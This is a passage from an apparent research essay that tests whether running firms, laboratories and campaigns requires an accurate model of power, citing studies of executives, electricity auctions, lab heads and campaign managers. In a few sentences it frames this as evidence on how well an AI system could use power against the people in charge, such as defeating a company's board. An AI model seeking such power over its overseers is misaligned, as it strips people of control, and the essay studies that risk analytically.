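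Many of those who answered "I don't know" may also have known whom to ask. In a large firm, a chief executive who can't recall a division's costs can get them from the finance director within minutes. The firm as a whole then has accurate information, even though no one person knows all of it.

More accuracy may not produce better results. Sutcliffe and Weber (2003), in *The high cost of accurate knowledge*, surveyed top executives about their companies' markets and compared their answers with later financial performance. Companies with moderately accurate executives did better than those with highly accurate or highly inaccurate ones. This finding is a correlation and concerns markets rather than power, but it fits the idea that executives need enough accuracy to act sensibly and may gain little from more. *Managers' perceptual errors revisited* (2010) offers calibration, the match between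 how confident people are and how much they know, as part of its explanation for how inaccurate managers can perform well.

The words "reasonable accuracy" can therefore set a high standard or a low one. If they mean that most beliefs about money, organizations and rivals must be close to the truth, some working executives probably fall short, which would mean that open-ended work does not require strategic awareness in that sense. If they mean about as accurate as people usually are, which is closer to Carlsmith's test questions, most executives could qualify despite large errors. The necessity hypothesis is more plausible under the lower standard. But we can then infer less from it about how well a system could use power against the people in charge, because defeating a company's board may take a more accurate understanding than running the company does.

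### Playing politics and understanding it

In a study of eight microcomputer firms near San Francisco, *Politics of Strategic Decision Making in High-Velocity Environments* (Eisenhardt and Bourgeois, 1988) found that more political executives tended to run less successful companies. This seems to count against the idea that understanding power helps executives. Eisenhardt and Bourgeois interviewed every member of each firm's top team in 1984 and 1985, and reconstructed one major decision at each firm from every participant's account.

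Eisenhardt and Bourgeois defined politics as the observable but often covert actions executives take to increase their power to influence a decision, such as forming coalitions behind the scenes, lobbying in private, withholding information and controlling the agenda. Politics was most common where the chief executive held the most power. At a firm they call First, the chairman scored 9.6 out of 10 for influence over major decisions, 3.5 points more than the next most powerful person. Colleagues of powerful chief executives formed alliances and insurgencies, while the chief executives themselves controlled and withheld information. The alliances were stable and often depended on things like age and office location. Politics was associated with poor company performance, which Eisenhardt and Bourgeois attribute to the time it takes and the information it keeps from people who need it.

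With only eight firms, it's hard to be sure about the cause. Domineering chief executives may have made bad decisions that would have hurt their companies even if nobody had plotted. Poor results could also have set colleagues against one another. A later study of 117 strategic decisions, *Political behavior does not (always) undermine strategic decision making*, found that top teams that shared power and worked closely together were better at limiting the damage from politics.

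The finding is evidence against playing politics, but not against understanding it. Eisenhardt and Bourgeois measured what executives did to gain influence, not how accurately they understood who had it. They gave executives in both the political and the less political firms questionnaires about power and alliances, and used the answers to map each team. Executives who preferred open discussion could still have known who was influential. Understanding power might even lead executives to avoid politics, because a chief executive who sees that hoarding decisions makes colleagues conspire has a good reason to share decision-making.

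## Executives and their rivals: telephone markets, electricity auctions and pricing

An executive can think hard about a competitor without ever meeting one, so a record of meetings is even less useful for studying how executives think about rivals than how they think about colleagues. Economists have therefore studied decisions whose results depend on what competitors do, and inferred how far the people making them had thought about those competitors. They have done this for American telephone companies choosing which cities to enter and for Texas power companies bidding in auctions. Marketing researchers asked managers directly what they had considered before changing a price or launching a product.

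### Levels of strategic reasoning

Game theorists sort players into levels by how many steps ahead they think. A level-0 firm ignores its rivals. A level-1 firm assumes its rivals are level 0 and chooses the best response. A level-2 firm assumes its rivals are level 1 and responds to that, and so on. The idea applies wherever both sides choose at the same time, such as when rival campaigns decide where to spend money, but a firm entering a new market is a simpler example.

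Suppose two firms must each decide whether to enter a market without knowing what the other will do. A firm earns 10 if it enters alone, loses 6 if its rival enters too, and gets nothing if it stays out. A level-0 firm enters half the time, as if tossing a coin. A level-1 firm that enters against it can expect

0.5 × 10 + 0.5 × (−6) = 2,

which is better than nothing, so it enters. A level-2 firm expects its level-1 rival to enter, which would mean a loss of 6, so it stays out. A level-3 firm expects its rival to stay out and therefore enters. The answer keeps alternating however many steps the firm takes.

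In standard game theory, the solution is instead an equilibrium, where neither firm could do better by changing only its own strategy. This game has a mixed equilibrium in which each firm enters with a probability *p* that makes entering and staying out equally good, so 10(1 − *p*) − 6*p* = 0, and *p* is 0.625. It also has two equilibria in which one firm enters and the other stays out. *Bounded rationality for relaxing best response and mutual consistency* (2021) reviews laboratory experiments in which people playing entry games didn't start at the mixed equilibrium but began to approach it with repeated play.

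Extra steps of reasoning help a firm only if they give it an accurate picture of its rival. If two level-1 firms meet, both enter and each loses 6. A level-2 firm avoids that loss against a level-1 rival by staying out, but if two level-2 firms meet, both stay out and neither earns the available profit of 10. A level-3 firm that meets a level-1 firm loses 6 because it overestimates its rival.

The studies of telephone and electricity companies use a version called the cognitive hierarchy, which Camerer, Ho and Chong proposed in 2004. Each firm believes that its rivals are a mixture of all the levels below its own. In the entry example, a level-2 firm would stay out only if it thought the chance that its rival was level 1 was more than one in four. In this version, firms at higher levels have more accurate beliefs because they leave out fewer of the levels their rivals may have. The average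 level in a population is written τ (tau).

Most people seem to take only a few steps of strategic reasoning. *On the Effect of Bounded Rationality in Mixed Duopoly Markets* (2024) cites an experiment by Arad and Rubinstein in which 84% of subjects chose strategies that matched levels 0 to 3. Even level 2 takes some sophistication, because a level-2 firm has to recognize that its rivals are thinking about their competitors, including itself.

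### Which cities to enter

Regional monopolies known as "Baby Bells" dominated local telephone service in the United States until the Telecommunications Act of 1996 opened it to competition. At roughly the same time, new companies had to decide which cities to enter, and many chose the same ones. Fred Goldstein's history of the industry suggests that they probably had not counted on sharing customers with one another.

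Goldfarb and Xiao (2011), in *Who Thinks about the Competition?*, found that companies with more experienced and better-educated managers tended to enter cities with fewer competitors. They studied 234 cities with populations between 100,000 and 1,000,000, and 96 companies licensed in at least one of the cities' states. In 1998, about 25 companies were licensed to operate in the average city but only two did, though 18 operated in one city. Goldfarb and Xiao searched company reports, directories and news archives for information on the chief executives' careers and degrees.

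The researchers couldn't observe what managers thought about rivals, so they inferred it from the pattern of entry. A company that misjudges its rivals makes two kinds of mistake, entering crowded cities and passing up empty ones. If companies with a certain kind of manager made fewer of these mistakes, after allowing for each city's population, businesses and other characteristics, the model estimated a higher τ for them. A level-0 firm in this model enters whenever the city would be profitable without any competitors, rather than tossing a coin. In the example above, it would always enter and a level-1 firm would stay out, so inferring a firm's level from its choice depends on what the researcher assumes about level 0.

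The average τ in 1998 was 2.59, which implies that about 7.5% of companies were at level 0, 19.4% at level 1, 25.2% at level 2 and 48% at level 3 or above. Among companies whose managers had little experience, τ was about 40% higher if the managers had a degree in economics or business. For managers without such a degree, going from one year of experience to five raised τ by 26%. For managers with the degree, the estimates imply that extra experience made almost no difference, so a degree and experience seem to substitute for each other. Graduates of very selective universities scored about 7% higher, but that result is fragile, as Goldfarb and Xiao found no link with university quality in a 2008 version of the study.

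Only about 42% of the 1998 companies were still operating independently in 2002, after telephone company stocks crashed in 2001. Companies with a higher estimated τ were more likely to survive, even after Goldfarb and Xiao accounted for each company's age and number of employees. However, differences in τ account for only about 5% of the variation in survival, and the estimate is imprecise. Survivors with a higher τ also had higher revenue, but that link was no longer statistically clear after the same adjustment.

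The inference rests on the strong assumption that experience and education helped managers predict their rivals but did not help them cut costs, set prices or run the business in other ways. Goldfarb and Xiao offer some support for it. Managers' backgrounds predicted survival across all licensed companies, but did not predict it in the expected direction among companies that had entered a city, which suggests that good managers gained mainly by choosing the right cities. Goldfarb and Xiao acknowledge that they cannot prove the assumption, and that educated managers may have had better inside information about their competitors' plans. This alternative matters little for the question of modeling power, because a manager who learns a rival's plans from a friend also has a more accurate model of the rival.

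### Bidding to supply electricity in Texas

It is usually hard to study how companies think about rivals because researchers don't know the companies' costs. A company that asks a high price may have misjudged its competitors, or it may just have expensive factories. Hortaçsu, Luco and colleagues (2019) avoided this problem in *Does Strategic Ability Affect Efficiency?* by studying Texas power companies, whose costs they could calculate from fuel prices and generator efficiency.

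Texas opened a wholesale electricity market in 2001. Power companies sell most of their output under contracts and tell the grid operator a day ahead how much they plan to produce. Demand never quite matches the plan, for example when an afternoon is hotter than expected, so the operator holds an hourly auction to adjust production. Each company submits the quantities it would supply at different prices. The operator finds the price at which supply meets demand, and every company trades at that price.

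A company with spare electricity should bid somewhat more than its costs, but how much more depends on its rivals. It can ask a lot if they will offer little extra electricity even at high prices, but an expensive bid won't sell if they will offer plenty.

Hortaçsu and colleagues assume that a level-0 company offers only what it needs to meet its contracts, whatever the price. A level-1 company thinks all its rivals do this, so it expects little competition and asks high prices for small amounts of extra power. Companies at higher levels expect more competition and offer more power at lower prices. The shape of a bid therefore indicates the company's level. The researchers studied 12 companies that together had 66% of the state's generating capacity. For 99 weekday evening auctions between August 2002 and January 2003, they compared each company's actual bids with the bids it would have made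 at levels 0 to 20.

Large companies reasoned much more deeply than small ones. The smallest of the 12, about a ninth the size of the largest, had roughly a 50% chance of being level 0 and a 35% chance of being level 1. Only the largest companies bid approximately as equilibrium theory predicts. One small company had nearly 400 megawatts of capacity available but offered only 35, at relatively high prices. No company except the very largest earned more than half of the extra profit it could have made over just meeting its contracts.

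The grid operator published everyone's combined bids two days after each auction. Every company except the largest would have made significantly more money if it had assumed that its rivals would bid as they had three days earlier, and responded to that. This strategy required no elaborate reasoning. A company can model its rivals accurately by looking up what they did last time, and may then never need to ask what they think about the company itself.

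A nuclear plant's two-month shutdown in the middle of the period provided a test that doesn't depend on assigning levels. The shutdown removed about 2,300 megawatts of cheap power, so a company that raised its price would face less competition. The three largest companies changed their bids accordingly. The three smallest did not, though they did respond when their own costs changed. They understood their own plants, but either did not notice that the competition had changed or did not see why it mattered to them.

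### Who does the thinking in a power company

The difference between large and small companies seems to come partly from the people they hired to bid. When Hortaçsu and colleagues accounted for whether a company's trading staff included anyone with a degree in economics, business or finance, the estimated effect of size fell by nearly four-fifths. Their staff data came from sources such as LinkedIn and involved some guesswork, but the data fit what they saw when they visited some of the companies in 2004. The larger companies had big trading floors, custom software and several employees with doctorates. The smaller ones had a few employees who knew mostly about running the plant and had little time for the auction. In a presentation of the study, they describe a trader at a city-owned utility who had spent two years on a trading desk and 22 years in system operations.

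The estimated level therefore describes a trading desk and may be weak evidence about the chief executive. A large company can respond skillfully to its rivals because its executives hired people to study them, as the division-of-labor hypothesis would predict. Hortaçsu and colleagues treat the levels as an "as-if" description of how companies manage their bidding. A company at level 0 may employ people who are able to think about rivals but haven't been asked to.

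It may even have been reasonable not to ask them, since the auctions handled only about 2% to 5% of the power traded. But responding well to rivals would have earned each company between $4.3 million and $37.4 million a year more than just meeting contracts, which looks like enough to pay for a trading desk.

Shallow reasoning also raised the cost of producing electricity, because companies with cheap plants bid too high to be selected and the operator had to use more expensive plants. Hortaçsu and colleagues estimated how costs would change if smaller companies reasoned like larger ones, or if a larger company took over a smaller one's bidding.

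| Change | Production costs when the grid needs more power | Production costs when it needs less |
|---|---|---|
| The six smallest companies reason like the median company | −6.95% | −18.4% |
| All companies above the median reason like the largest | −2.71% | −13.42% |
| The smallest and largest companies merge their bidding | −2.62% | −6.49% |
| The median and largest companies merge their bidding | +10.29% | +10.37% |
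| The two largest companies merge their bidding | +18.38% | +48.72% |

Most of the gain comes from bringing the least sophisticated companies up to an ordinary standard. The mergers show why understanding rivals should be distinguished from having market power. Transferring the smallest company's plants to better bidders lowers costs. But when two large companies merge, there is less misunderstanding to correct, and the merged company uses its market power to raise prices.

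These estimates depend heavily on modeling. Pakes (2017), discussing *Does Strategic Ability Affect Efficiency?*, noted that the study had to make detailed, previously untested assumptions, though he thought researchers had to start somewhere. *Going... going... wrong* (Rasooly 2021) tested a level-based model in laboratory auctions and found that the standard equilibrium model predicted bids clearly better. The levels that best fitted the bids were implausibly high and were unrelated to the levels inferred from another game in the same experiment.

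In Texas, however, the level-based model did better. Hortaçsu and colleagues estimated it without data from the nuclear shutdown, then used it to predict profits during the shutdown. It explained 56% of the variation, against 25% for a model in which every company responds perfectly to its rivals. Rasooly's result is a good reason not to treat a company's level as a fixed trait across markets, but it doesn't cast doubt on the simpler findings that small companies ignored the shutdown and that copying last week's data would have raised their profits.

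### What managers say they considered

When managers explain a decision, they rarely mention how competitors will react. In *Reasoning About Competitive Reactions*, Montgomery, Moore and Urbany (2003) distinguish three ways of thinking about a competitor: describing what it is like and has done, predicting what it will do next, and predicting how it will respond to the manager's own move. They call only the last of these strategic competitive reasoning. A company needs roughly this kind of reasoning when rivals can answer a price cut with one of their own.

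In the first study, business students interviewed managers who had recently changed a price or introduced a new product. The students did not know the purpose of the research. They asked what the key considerations had been, and then what questions the manager would ask before making a similar move today. The interviews produced complete answers about 57 pricing decisions and 44 new products, and two coders sorted the answers by whether and how they mentioned competitors.

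Only 5% of the managers who had changed a price, or about three people, mentioned having considered how competitors would react. When they imagined making a similar decision now, 18% mentioned it, and several regretted not having thought of it the first time. Managers talked most about internal matters such as costs, profit goals and capacity. They mentioned competitors about as often as customers, but mostly what competitors had already done or were doing. A belief that competitors were passive doesn't explain the omission, since 44% of all the managers in the study described reactions in their market as swift, and only 14% said that competitors often hardly reacted at all.

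These figures are probably too low because the questions were open-ended. A manager who worried about a price war may have forgotten to mention it or thought it too obvious to say. The interviews also varied in quality, so Montgomery and colleagues ran a more controlled study with 47 executives playing Markstrat3, a business simulation in which competitors' actions strongly affect each team's results. The executives described what they would consider before choosing a market for a new product, raising an advertising budget and cutting a price. Strategic competitive reasoning was again uncommon.

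The researchers then showed these results to other experienced managers and to specialists in gathering information about competitors, and asked for explanations. They thought that managers saw little benefit in predicting reactions, and that this mattered more than the effort and expense. Information about competitors is hard to get, and predictions based on it are uncertain. Urbany, Montgomery and Moore (2001), in *Competitive Reactions and Modes of Competitive Reasoning*, give another reason from an earlier version of the work, that managers prefer factors they can measure and justify to other people. A price based on a spreadsheet of costs is easier to defend to colleagues than one based on a guess about what a competitor will do.

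Managers may be underestimating the return on predicting competitors' reactions. In *Perceiving Competitive Reactions*, Montgomery and Clark asked teams in an earlier version of the simulation to report their own reactions to competitors and the reactions they thought competitors had made to them. The teams missed 79% of the reactions, and missing them significantly hurt performance. A manager who doesn't notice reactions will see little point in predicting them. Montgomery and Urbany (1998), in *Rational Strategic Reasoning*, suggest that this neglect can sustain itself, because the information a firm gathers depends on how it has made decisions in the past. They add that some firms instead pay too much attention to competitors.

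### How good a model of rivals a company needs

Companies can evidently operate with shallow models of their rivals. More than half of the telephone companies were at level 2 or below, some Texas companies probably ignored their rivals in the auctions altogether, and few managers mentioned competitors' reactions to a price change. These cases would refute the necessity hypothesis if it meant that nobody can run a company without reasoning several steps ahead about competitors.

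These findings are consistent with the weaker claim that running a company takes some model of power. A Texas utility that ignored its rivals in the hourly auction still had to negotiate contracts for most of its power and deal with regulators, and the study measured neither. Bidding in an hourly auction is a much narrower task than running the company. Choosing which cities to enter is closer to open-ended work, but those estimates cover only one of the four things to model, so a company that predicts its rivals badly might still understand its investors very well.

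The advantage hypothesis has better support. Deeper or more accurate models of rivals were linked to survival in the telephone industry and would have raised profits in the Texas electricity auctions. They are probably most valuable when several companies commit themselves at the same time and can't easily back out. One telephone company took between six and 18 months to build its network in a city, so a manager who misjudged the competition could not quickly correct the mistake. A Texas electricity company could correct its bid within the hour and learn what it needed from published data.

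All of this concerns local models. To predict whether another telephone company will enter a city, an executive needs some understanding of that company, and perhaps of how it sees the executive's own company, but not a general model.

### Are surviving companies a biased sample?

If companies that understand their rivals poorly tend to fail early, a study of established companies will exaggerate how well companies usually understand them. The telephone data allow a partial check, because they include companies that later failed. The average τ rose from 2.59 in 1998 to 4.35 in 2002, after the wave of failures. A researcher who began in 2002 would have concluded that telephone companies thought far more deeply about competition than the original group had.

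Failures may not explain the whole rise. Goldfarb and Xiao point out that by 2002 companies could see where their competitors had already gone instead of guessing. The survivors may also have learned from experience, and the data don't show how much of the rise came from learning and how much from the exit of weaker companies. Some companies in the 2002 data still had a τ below 1.

Texas showed little sign of either process. Companies offered no more power in the second year of the auctions than in the first, and only one of those that Hortaçsu and colleagues analyzed had been sold by 2005. Income from contracts probably protected companies that bid badly. Survivor bias is therefore less of a worry in Texas, but the market is also a weak test of what a company needs when its survival is at stake.

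Survivor bias strengthens the main finding of the pricing interviews. The managers all worked for companies that were still in business, and 79% described their company as a market leader or major player. If companies that ignored competitors' reactions had already failed, these managers should have mentioned reactions often. They seldom did, which suggests that a company can do well for a long time without its managers habitually predicting how competitors will react.

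## Principal investigators: running a laboratory and keeping it funded

A research laboratory usually has little to sell, and much of its money comes from funders who decide every few years whether to keep paying. The principal investigator who heads the laboratory therefore can't ignore them for long, whereas a company whose managers rarely think about competitors can carry on as long as customers keep buying.

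Principal investigators choose problems that may take years, hire and train people, apply for grants, and get papers past editors and reviewers. They make sure the laboratory follows the rules on matters such as animal research and patients' privacy. They also need the goodwill of their department, which can affect their space, teaching and promotion. The work is open-ended because investigators choose the problems and have to make sense of unexpected results. Most of their other duties involve someone who can give or withhold something the laboratory needs.

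### A week away from the bench

In *Science in Action*, Bruno Latour contrasts two scientists in one California laboratory who are both working on a brain substance he calls pandorin. One observer follows the head of the laboratory, "the boss", for a week, while another stays with one of his colleagues.

The boss is at his bench on the first day and spends most of the second on the telephone. He then flies to Aberdeen to see a scientist who doubts that pandorin is a distinct substance. In France he discusses patents and clinical trials with a drug company, and a new laboratory with the Ministry of Health. In Washington he asks the President for more research money, alongside representatives of diabetic patients. He presses the board of the journal *Endocrinology* to bring in more brain scientists, and over lunch at the National Academy of Sciences he and his colleagues discuss how to vote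 somebody down. Back in California, reviewers inspect his laboratory for a million-dollar grant. He also visits a slaughterhouse to ask the workers to cut up sheep's heads without damaging the part of the brain he needs.

The boss's week involves all four things to model. He deals with resources at the ministry and the site visit, with the politics of his profession at the academy and the journal, and with an opponent in Aberdeen. He also uses his own leverage. When a Swedish scientist shows him a new instrument, he promises to advertise it and hands over some pandorin for testing. The day after the French ministry agrees to relax its regulations for him, he attacks French science policy at a press conference. He may have judged that the ministry wanted the laboratory too much to take offense, or he may have been tired and irritable.

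His colleague spends the same week in the laboratory, twelve hours a day. She says she is "just doing science" and wants to stay away from lawyers, industry and government. She is a little condescending about her boss's trip.

After a year, the two observers compare notes. The colleague has published in a section of *Endocrinology* that the boss created. A fellowship from a diabetes association, which followed his speech in Washington, pays for her new technician. The slaughterhouse sends cleaner tissue, two graduate students have joined her after taking his course, and she has the Swedish instrument. She can concentrate on experiments because he has been out finding money and support for them. He depends on her just as much, because her experiments have to bear out what he has promised about pandorin. Latour concludes that both of them are doing science, and that the purer the work inside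 a laboratory looks, the more somebody else has had to do outside it to get it funded.

The boss acts as his colleague's intermediary, which fits the division-of-labor hypothesis, so her lack of interest in power is not evidence against the necessity hypothesis. The arrangement may also be temporary, because the French ministry has offered her a laboratory of her own, and if she accepts, she will have to do the traveling herself. The week is described to illustrate an argument, and it can't show how many laboratories work like this.

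Latour also describes a project for which nobody found the money. João Dellacruz, an engineer in São Paulo, was designing advanced computer chips with his boss. They expected Brazil to protect its own computer industry, and joked that whoever controlled the chips would rule it. The government restricted imports of computers but not chips, and the foreign chips were better and cheaper. His boss left for a job in Belgium. A state committee turned down João's request for equipment because too few people worked in his field. With nobody left to criticize his designs, he could no longer tell which of his ideas were sound.

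João's story shows that a specialist who loses support can lose the ability to do the work as well as the salary. It is weaker evidence that he needed to understand power better. He and his boss had thought about it but guessed wrong about the government. A more accurate forecast might only have led João to leave too.

### The cycle of credit

In the 1970s Latour spent nearly two years watching endocrinologists at the Salk Institute. He and the sociologist Steve Woolgar then described scientific careers as a cycle of credit. Good data make a paper convincing, which makes other scientists more willing to believe its author. That reputation helps the author win grants and positions, which pay for the staff and instruments that produce more data. Each step converts one kind of credit into another, and a failure anywhere slows the whole cycle. One scientist at the institute remarked that a colleague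 called Ray would be fired if he couldn't get a particular test to work, because the laboratory had already put so much into the substance the test was meant to measure.

"Credit" here means credibility more than prizes or thanks. In the early 1970s, researchers isolated the hormone somatostatin while working on something unrelated to diabetes. Diabetes researchers immediately took it up for their own experiments because it suppressed another hormone that had been confusing their measurements. They had reason to use it whether or not they wanted to honor the people who had found it.

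Scientists need money to collect data, and they need data to win more money, whether they care about curing disease, getting tenure or only finding the truth. Even a scientist with no desire for power therefore has to acquire some, at least in the form of staff, equipment and a reputation.

Scientists can acquire power without modeling it, though. An investigator could go around the cycle for years by producing careful results and letting other people notice them. We can't tell from the cycle alone how much scientists foresee of what happens to them.

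Some of the modeling is hard to separate from the science itself. At the Salk Institute, an older scientist looked at a younger colleague's measurements and told him that with so much noise he would never convince anyone good, which was a judgment about both the data and the audience. Another scientist expected a rival claim to fail before he had tested it, because he had visited the laboratory it came from and disliked what he saw in the records. Scientists can't check everything they read, so they have to know whom to believe. This knowledge is part of a local model of power, since a scientist whom others believe can get a claim accepted or rejected, but a scientist can have it without knowing who controls the grants.

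### Two-fifths of research time

*2012 Faculty Workload Survey* (Schneider, Ness and colleagues, 2014) has the best figures on the work that funding requires of investigators. It collected answers from 13,453 principal investigators with US federal grants, 26% of those asked. They estimated that 42% of their research time on federal projects went to meeting requirements. The result was almost the same in a 2005 survey of 6,295 investigators.

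More recent figures are similar or slightly higher. The National Academies' *Simplifying Research Regulations and Policies* (2025) puts the share at more than 40%. Helman, Nichols and Pritt (2025) give 44% in a presentation of that report, under the same title, to university research administrators.

It would be a mistake to conclude that investigators spend two-fifths of their time thinking about power. Schneider and colleagues divide the time as follows:

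| Activity | Share of research time on federal projects |
|---|---|
| Active research | 57.7% |
| Preparing proposals | 15.4% |
| Administration after the award | 13.6% |
| Preparing reports | 7.6% |
| Administration before the award | 5.7% |

Only the proposals, a little over a third of the total burden, are clearly attempts to win something from other people. An investigator writing one has to guess what reviewers will like and what other laboratories will offer, but much of the writing is ordinary scientific planning. The rest of the burden is mostly compliance, such as accounting for money, certifying how staff spend their hours, and getting approval for research on people or animals. These tasks require an investigator to know the rules, but seldom to have any idea who made them or how those people might change them.

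Somebody else could do part of this work. The investigators thought that adequate help would cut the share from 42% to about 31%, saving roughly four hours a week. All these figures are estimates from memory, and people who resent paperwork may have been more likely to answer a survey about it.

### What admired investigators say they do

Interviews with successful investigators give a very different impression from the boss's week. For *The lab management practices of “Research Exemplars” that foster research rigor*, Antes, Kuykendall and DuBois (2019) asked nearly 1,500 deans, department chairs and research administrators, along with other investigators, to nominate federally funded scientists known for both excellent research and integrity. They received 81 nominations, had a panel of scientists review most of them, and interviewed 52 people by telephone for about an hour each. On average,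 the interviewees had spent 28 years in research, had won nearly $27 million in grants and led a team of 12.

Antes and colleagues coded the transcripts for practices that kept research rigorous and within the rules. At least half of the investigators mentioned each of these eight:

| Practice | Share of the 52 investigators |
|---|---|
| Hold regular team meetings | 83% |
| Share ownership and decisions | 73% |
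| Supervise and guide people | 71% |
| Train people sufficiently | 67% |
| Encourage a positive attitude to compliance | 65% |
| Scrutinize data and findings | 61% |
| State values and expectations | 60% |
| Follow standard procedures | 50% |

The investigators thought four of the eight practices also helped to build good relationships within the team: meetings, shared ownership, supervision and stated values. Many investigators wanted people to feel safe admitting a mistake. Fewer investigators mentioned the other nine practices, such as repeating experiments and backing up data. None of the 17 practices is about outdoing a rival, winning a grant or gaining influence in a department.

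A few of the answers come close. Some investigators cultivate the officials who approve their studies. One gets to know the members of the ethics review board personally, invites them to the laboratory and asks their opinion on difficult decisions. This is sensible both for staying on good terms with people who can stop a study and for running the study ethically. Another investigator asks "even the opposition" to criticize unpublished work. He described this as a way to catch errors, but critics who have already had a say may also be easier to deal with later.

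The interviews are poor evidence that good investigators ignore power. Antes and colleagues asked the investigators to concentrate on their own teams, with questions about rigor, relationships and compliance, so someone who thinks about competitors every day would have had little reason to mention them. The 48 who seek grants submit more than five proposals a year, so they must think about funders fairly often. Scientific American's *How to Be a Great Leader in Science* describes a successful scientist who tells his group that they may be competing with other laboratories but are a team inside their own.

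The sample also leaves out the people who would best test the necessity hypothesis. Every nominee had to have federal funding, and 80% of the nominators were administrators, deans or department chairs. The sample would probably not have included a brilliant scientist who kept losing grants or had fallen out with the department, or someone like Katalin Karikó during the years when her messenger RNA research was short of support.

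The interviews do give reason to doubt that the boss is typical of the whole profession. The investigators interviewed worked in the same building as their teams 4.7 days a week on average. They kept large laboratories funded without constant travel, perhaps because they worked in established fields and didn't have to create a new one. Proposals and telephone calls can also achieve much of what the boss traveled to do.

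### When the politics changed in 2025

In 2025 the US government canceled many research grants that investigators had already won, often because the subjects no longer fit the administration's priorities. An investigator might have known exactly what the review panel wanted, which official managed the program and which competitors were applying, and still have lost the money for a reason that involved none of them. Knowing the people around a grant program had been enough for a whole career, but suddenly it was not, because it did not include an understanding of national politics.

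The National Academies report that some of that year's federal actions, which came quickly and without enough guidance on how to carry them out, added to administrative work and created uncertainty, especially at research universities. The rules had already been changing fast before then. Of the research regulations and policies that the government had adopted or substantially changed since 1991, 62% dated from 2014 to 2024.

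Investigators now had a reason to follow national politics, but it isn't clear that following it protected them. Those who saw the cancellations coming could have looked for private money or described their projects differently, but if their whole subject had fallen out of favor, they could do little except change subjects. To show that political understanding helped, a study would have to find that research survived more often when investigators had anticipated the change better than others in their field.

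Much of the response came from organizations. For example, the Association of American Universities sued the National Science Foundation, a major federal funder, in one of the legal cases that the National Academies cite. An investigator at a member university could benefit from the case without understanding it. Universities and their associations acted as intermediaries, much as the boss did for his colleague, though an intermediary that fights for universities in general may not save any particular laboratory.

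Investigators did not have to learn anything new to do the science itself, since an experiment that was well designed in 2024 was still well designed a year later. They had to learn about the administration only to deal with the funding system.

### Would guaranteed money be enough?

If principal investigators need to understand power only because they compete for grants, secure funding should remove that need. It would certainly remove some of their weekly work.

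| What the boss did | What he needed | Would guaranteed money make it unnecessary? |
|---|---|---|
| Hosted reviewers for a million-dollar grant | Money | Yes |
| Appealed to the President | Money, trained researchers and faster drug testing | Partly |
| Pressed the journal to add brain scientists | Reviewers who understood the field | No |
| Met the skeptic in Aberdeen | Acceptance of the finding | No |
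| Asked psychiatrists to start a trial | Patients | No |
| Argued at the slaughterhouse | Undamaged tissue | No |

The last four tasks require cooperation from people who don't work for him. Money helps with some of them, but it won't win over a skeptic in Aberdeen. He needs some understanding of what other people want and what they can refuse, but it can be limited to the particular people involved and doesn't require a general model. To get better tissue from a slaughterhouse, for example, he has to know who runs the cutting line and how a change would burden them.

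The geologist Charles Lyell had a private income of £400 a year from his father in the late 1820s, but he still had to think about politics. According to Latour, geology was not yet a profession. The Oxford clerics who taught the history of the earth could ignore Lyell's arguments or answer them with scripture, and amateurs could drop out of a debate whenever they liked. Lyell needed their fossils and their attention, so he had to consider how far he could shock them. A geologist with the same income a century later would have had professional colleagues who were obliged to answer him, and would have had to do much less of this reasoning. Lyell is an imperfect test of whether a private income frees a scientist from politics, though, because he also needed paying audiences. His allowance was too small to support a family and a collection.

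Better evidence would come from modern investigators whose employer funds them directly. The US National Institutes of Health has an internal research program whose scientists do not seek grants, and four of the 52 investigators whom Antes and colleagues interviewed worked there. Their peers considered these four exemplary, so people can evidently run a laboratory very well without competing for outside money. An AI system running a laboratory could be funded the same way. But somebody still has to obtain the money from Congress and divide it among the laboratories, and the four may have had to keep that person's confidence. Antes and colleagues do not report the four investigators' answers separately, so we cannot tell whether they thought about power any less than the 48 who had to apply for grants.

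## Campaign managers: dividing money and time against an opponent

Guaranteed money might free the head of a laboratory from thinking about competitors, but a campaign manager would still have to, because only one candidate can win the office. Anything that helps the opponent hurts the manager's own side. Managers decide where to spend money, where the candidate goes each day and when to attack, often before they know what the other campaign will do. Robby Mook, who managed Hillary Clinton's 2016 presidential campaign, told the documentary series FRONTLINE that making decisions about resources is a campaign manager's job.

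### What managers say they were watching

After every presidential election since 1972, the Institute of Politics at Harvard has invited senior staff from the rival campaigns to explain what they did. According to the institute's *Campaign Managers Conference*, participants sometimes defend their choices as well as explain them. They already know who won and are speaking in front of reporters and possible employers, so they probably make their decisions sound more deliberate than they were. But unlike chief executives' diaries, their accounts include what they were thinking about the other side.

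Managers need to know how much money will come in, and their forecasts can be badly wrong. Bernie Sanders's team expected to raise between $30 million and $50 million in the 2016 Democratic primaries but raised over $230 million, mostly from small donors online, according to Mic's *4 things we learned about 2016 from Harvard's big campaign post-mortem*. In the 2024 Republican primaries, former Arkansas governor Asa Hutchinson wanted to compete in five states, but his manager, Rob Burgess, didn't know how to pay for it. Good Morning America's *Harris adviser says VP ran 'flawless' campaign* reports that Burgess left because he didn't want Hutchinson to mortgage his house or the campaign to go into debt.

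The timing of spending matters as well as the amount. Barack Obama's campaign advertised heavily in the summer of 2012 and less in the fall. According to CommonWealth Beacon, his strategist David Axelrod argued that people disregard advertisements by September and that Mitt Romney had spent too late. The Republican strategist Rick Davis saw a danger in spending early. He told PBS that states change during a campaign, and doubted that Obama's many offices in North Carolina had been a good investment.

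Obama's team waited before committing fully to Florida. ABC News' *New Revelations From Obama/Romney Campaign on Immigration, Facebook and That Eastwood Speech* (2012) reports that the campaign had already invested a lot there but did not advertise in the expensive Miami market until it had seen the polls in mid-September. The campaign could experiment partly because Obama had no challenger in his own party. According to KCUR, Romney had spent millions on winning his nomination, while Obama's staff had time to find out what worked.

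A campaign can raise more money but can't get more time, which Mook called its most precious resource. Kamala Harris had 107 days to campaign after Joe Biden withdrew in July 2024. Donald Trump's campaign needed about twice as long to arrange an outdoor rally after the first attempt to assassinate him, according to Good Morning America's *Trump, Harris teams reflect on tumultuous summer*.

Campaign managers also have to consider people on their own side. Harvard Gazette's *How the presidency was won, lost* (2024) reports that Harris's deputy manager, Quentin Fulks, thought passing over her for an open primary would have risked alienating Black women, an important group of Democratic voters. Harris's staff also had to secure the convention delegates and merge her team with Biden's.

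Consultants have their own interests. In Campaigns & Elections' *Shop Talk*, a discussion among four managers, Mark Harris recalls a race whose manager could not control consultants fighting over how much money they would make. Dan Kelly, another of the four, says that candidates often want an old friend nearby, and that a manager has to involve the friend in a way that makes the candidate comfortable. Managers therefore need to know who influences the candidate as well as who influences the voters.

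### Reasoning about the opponent

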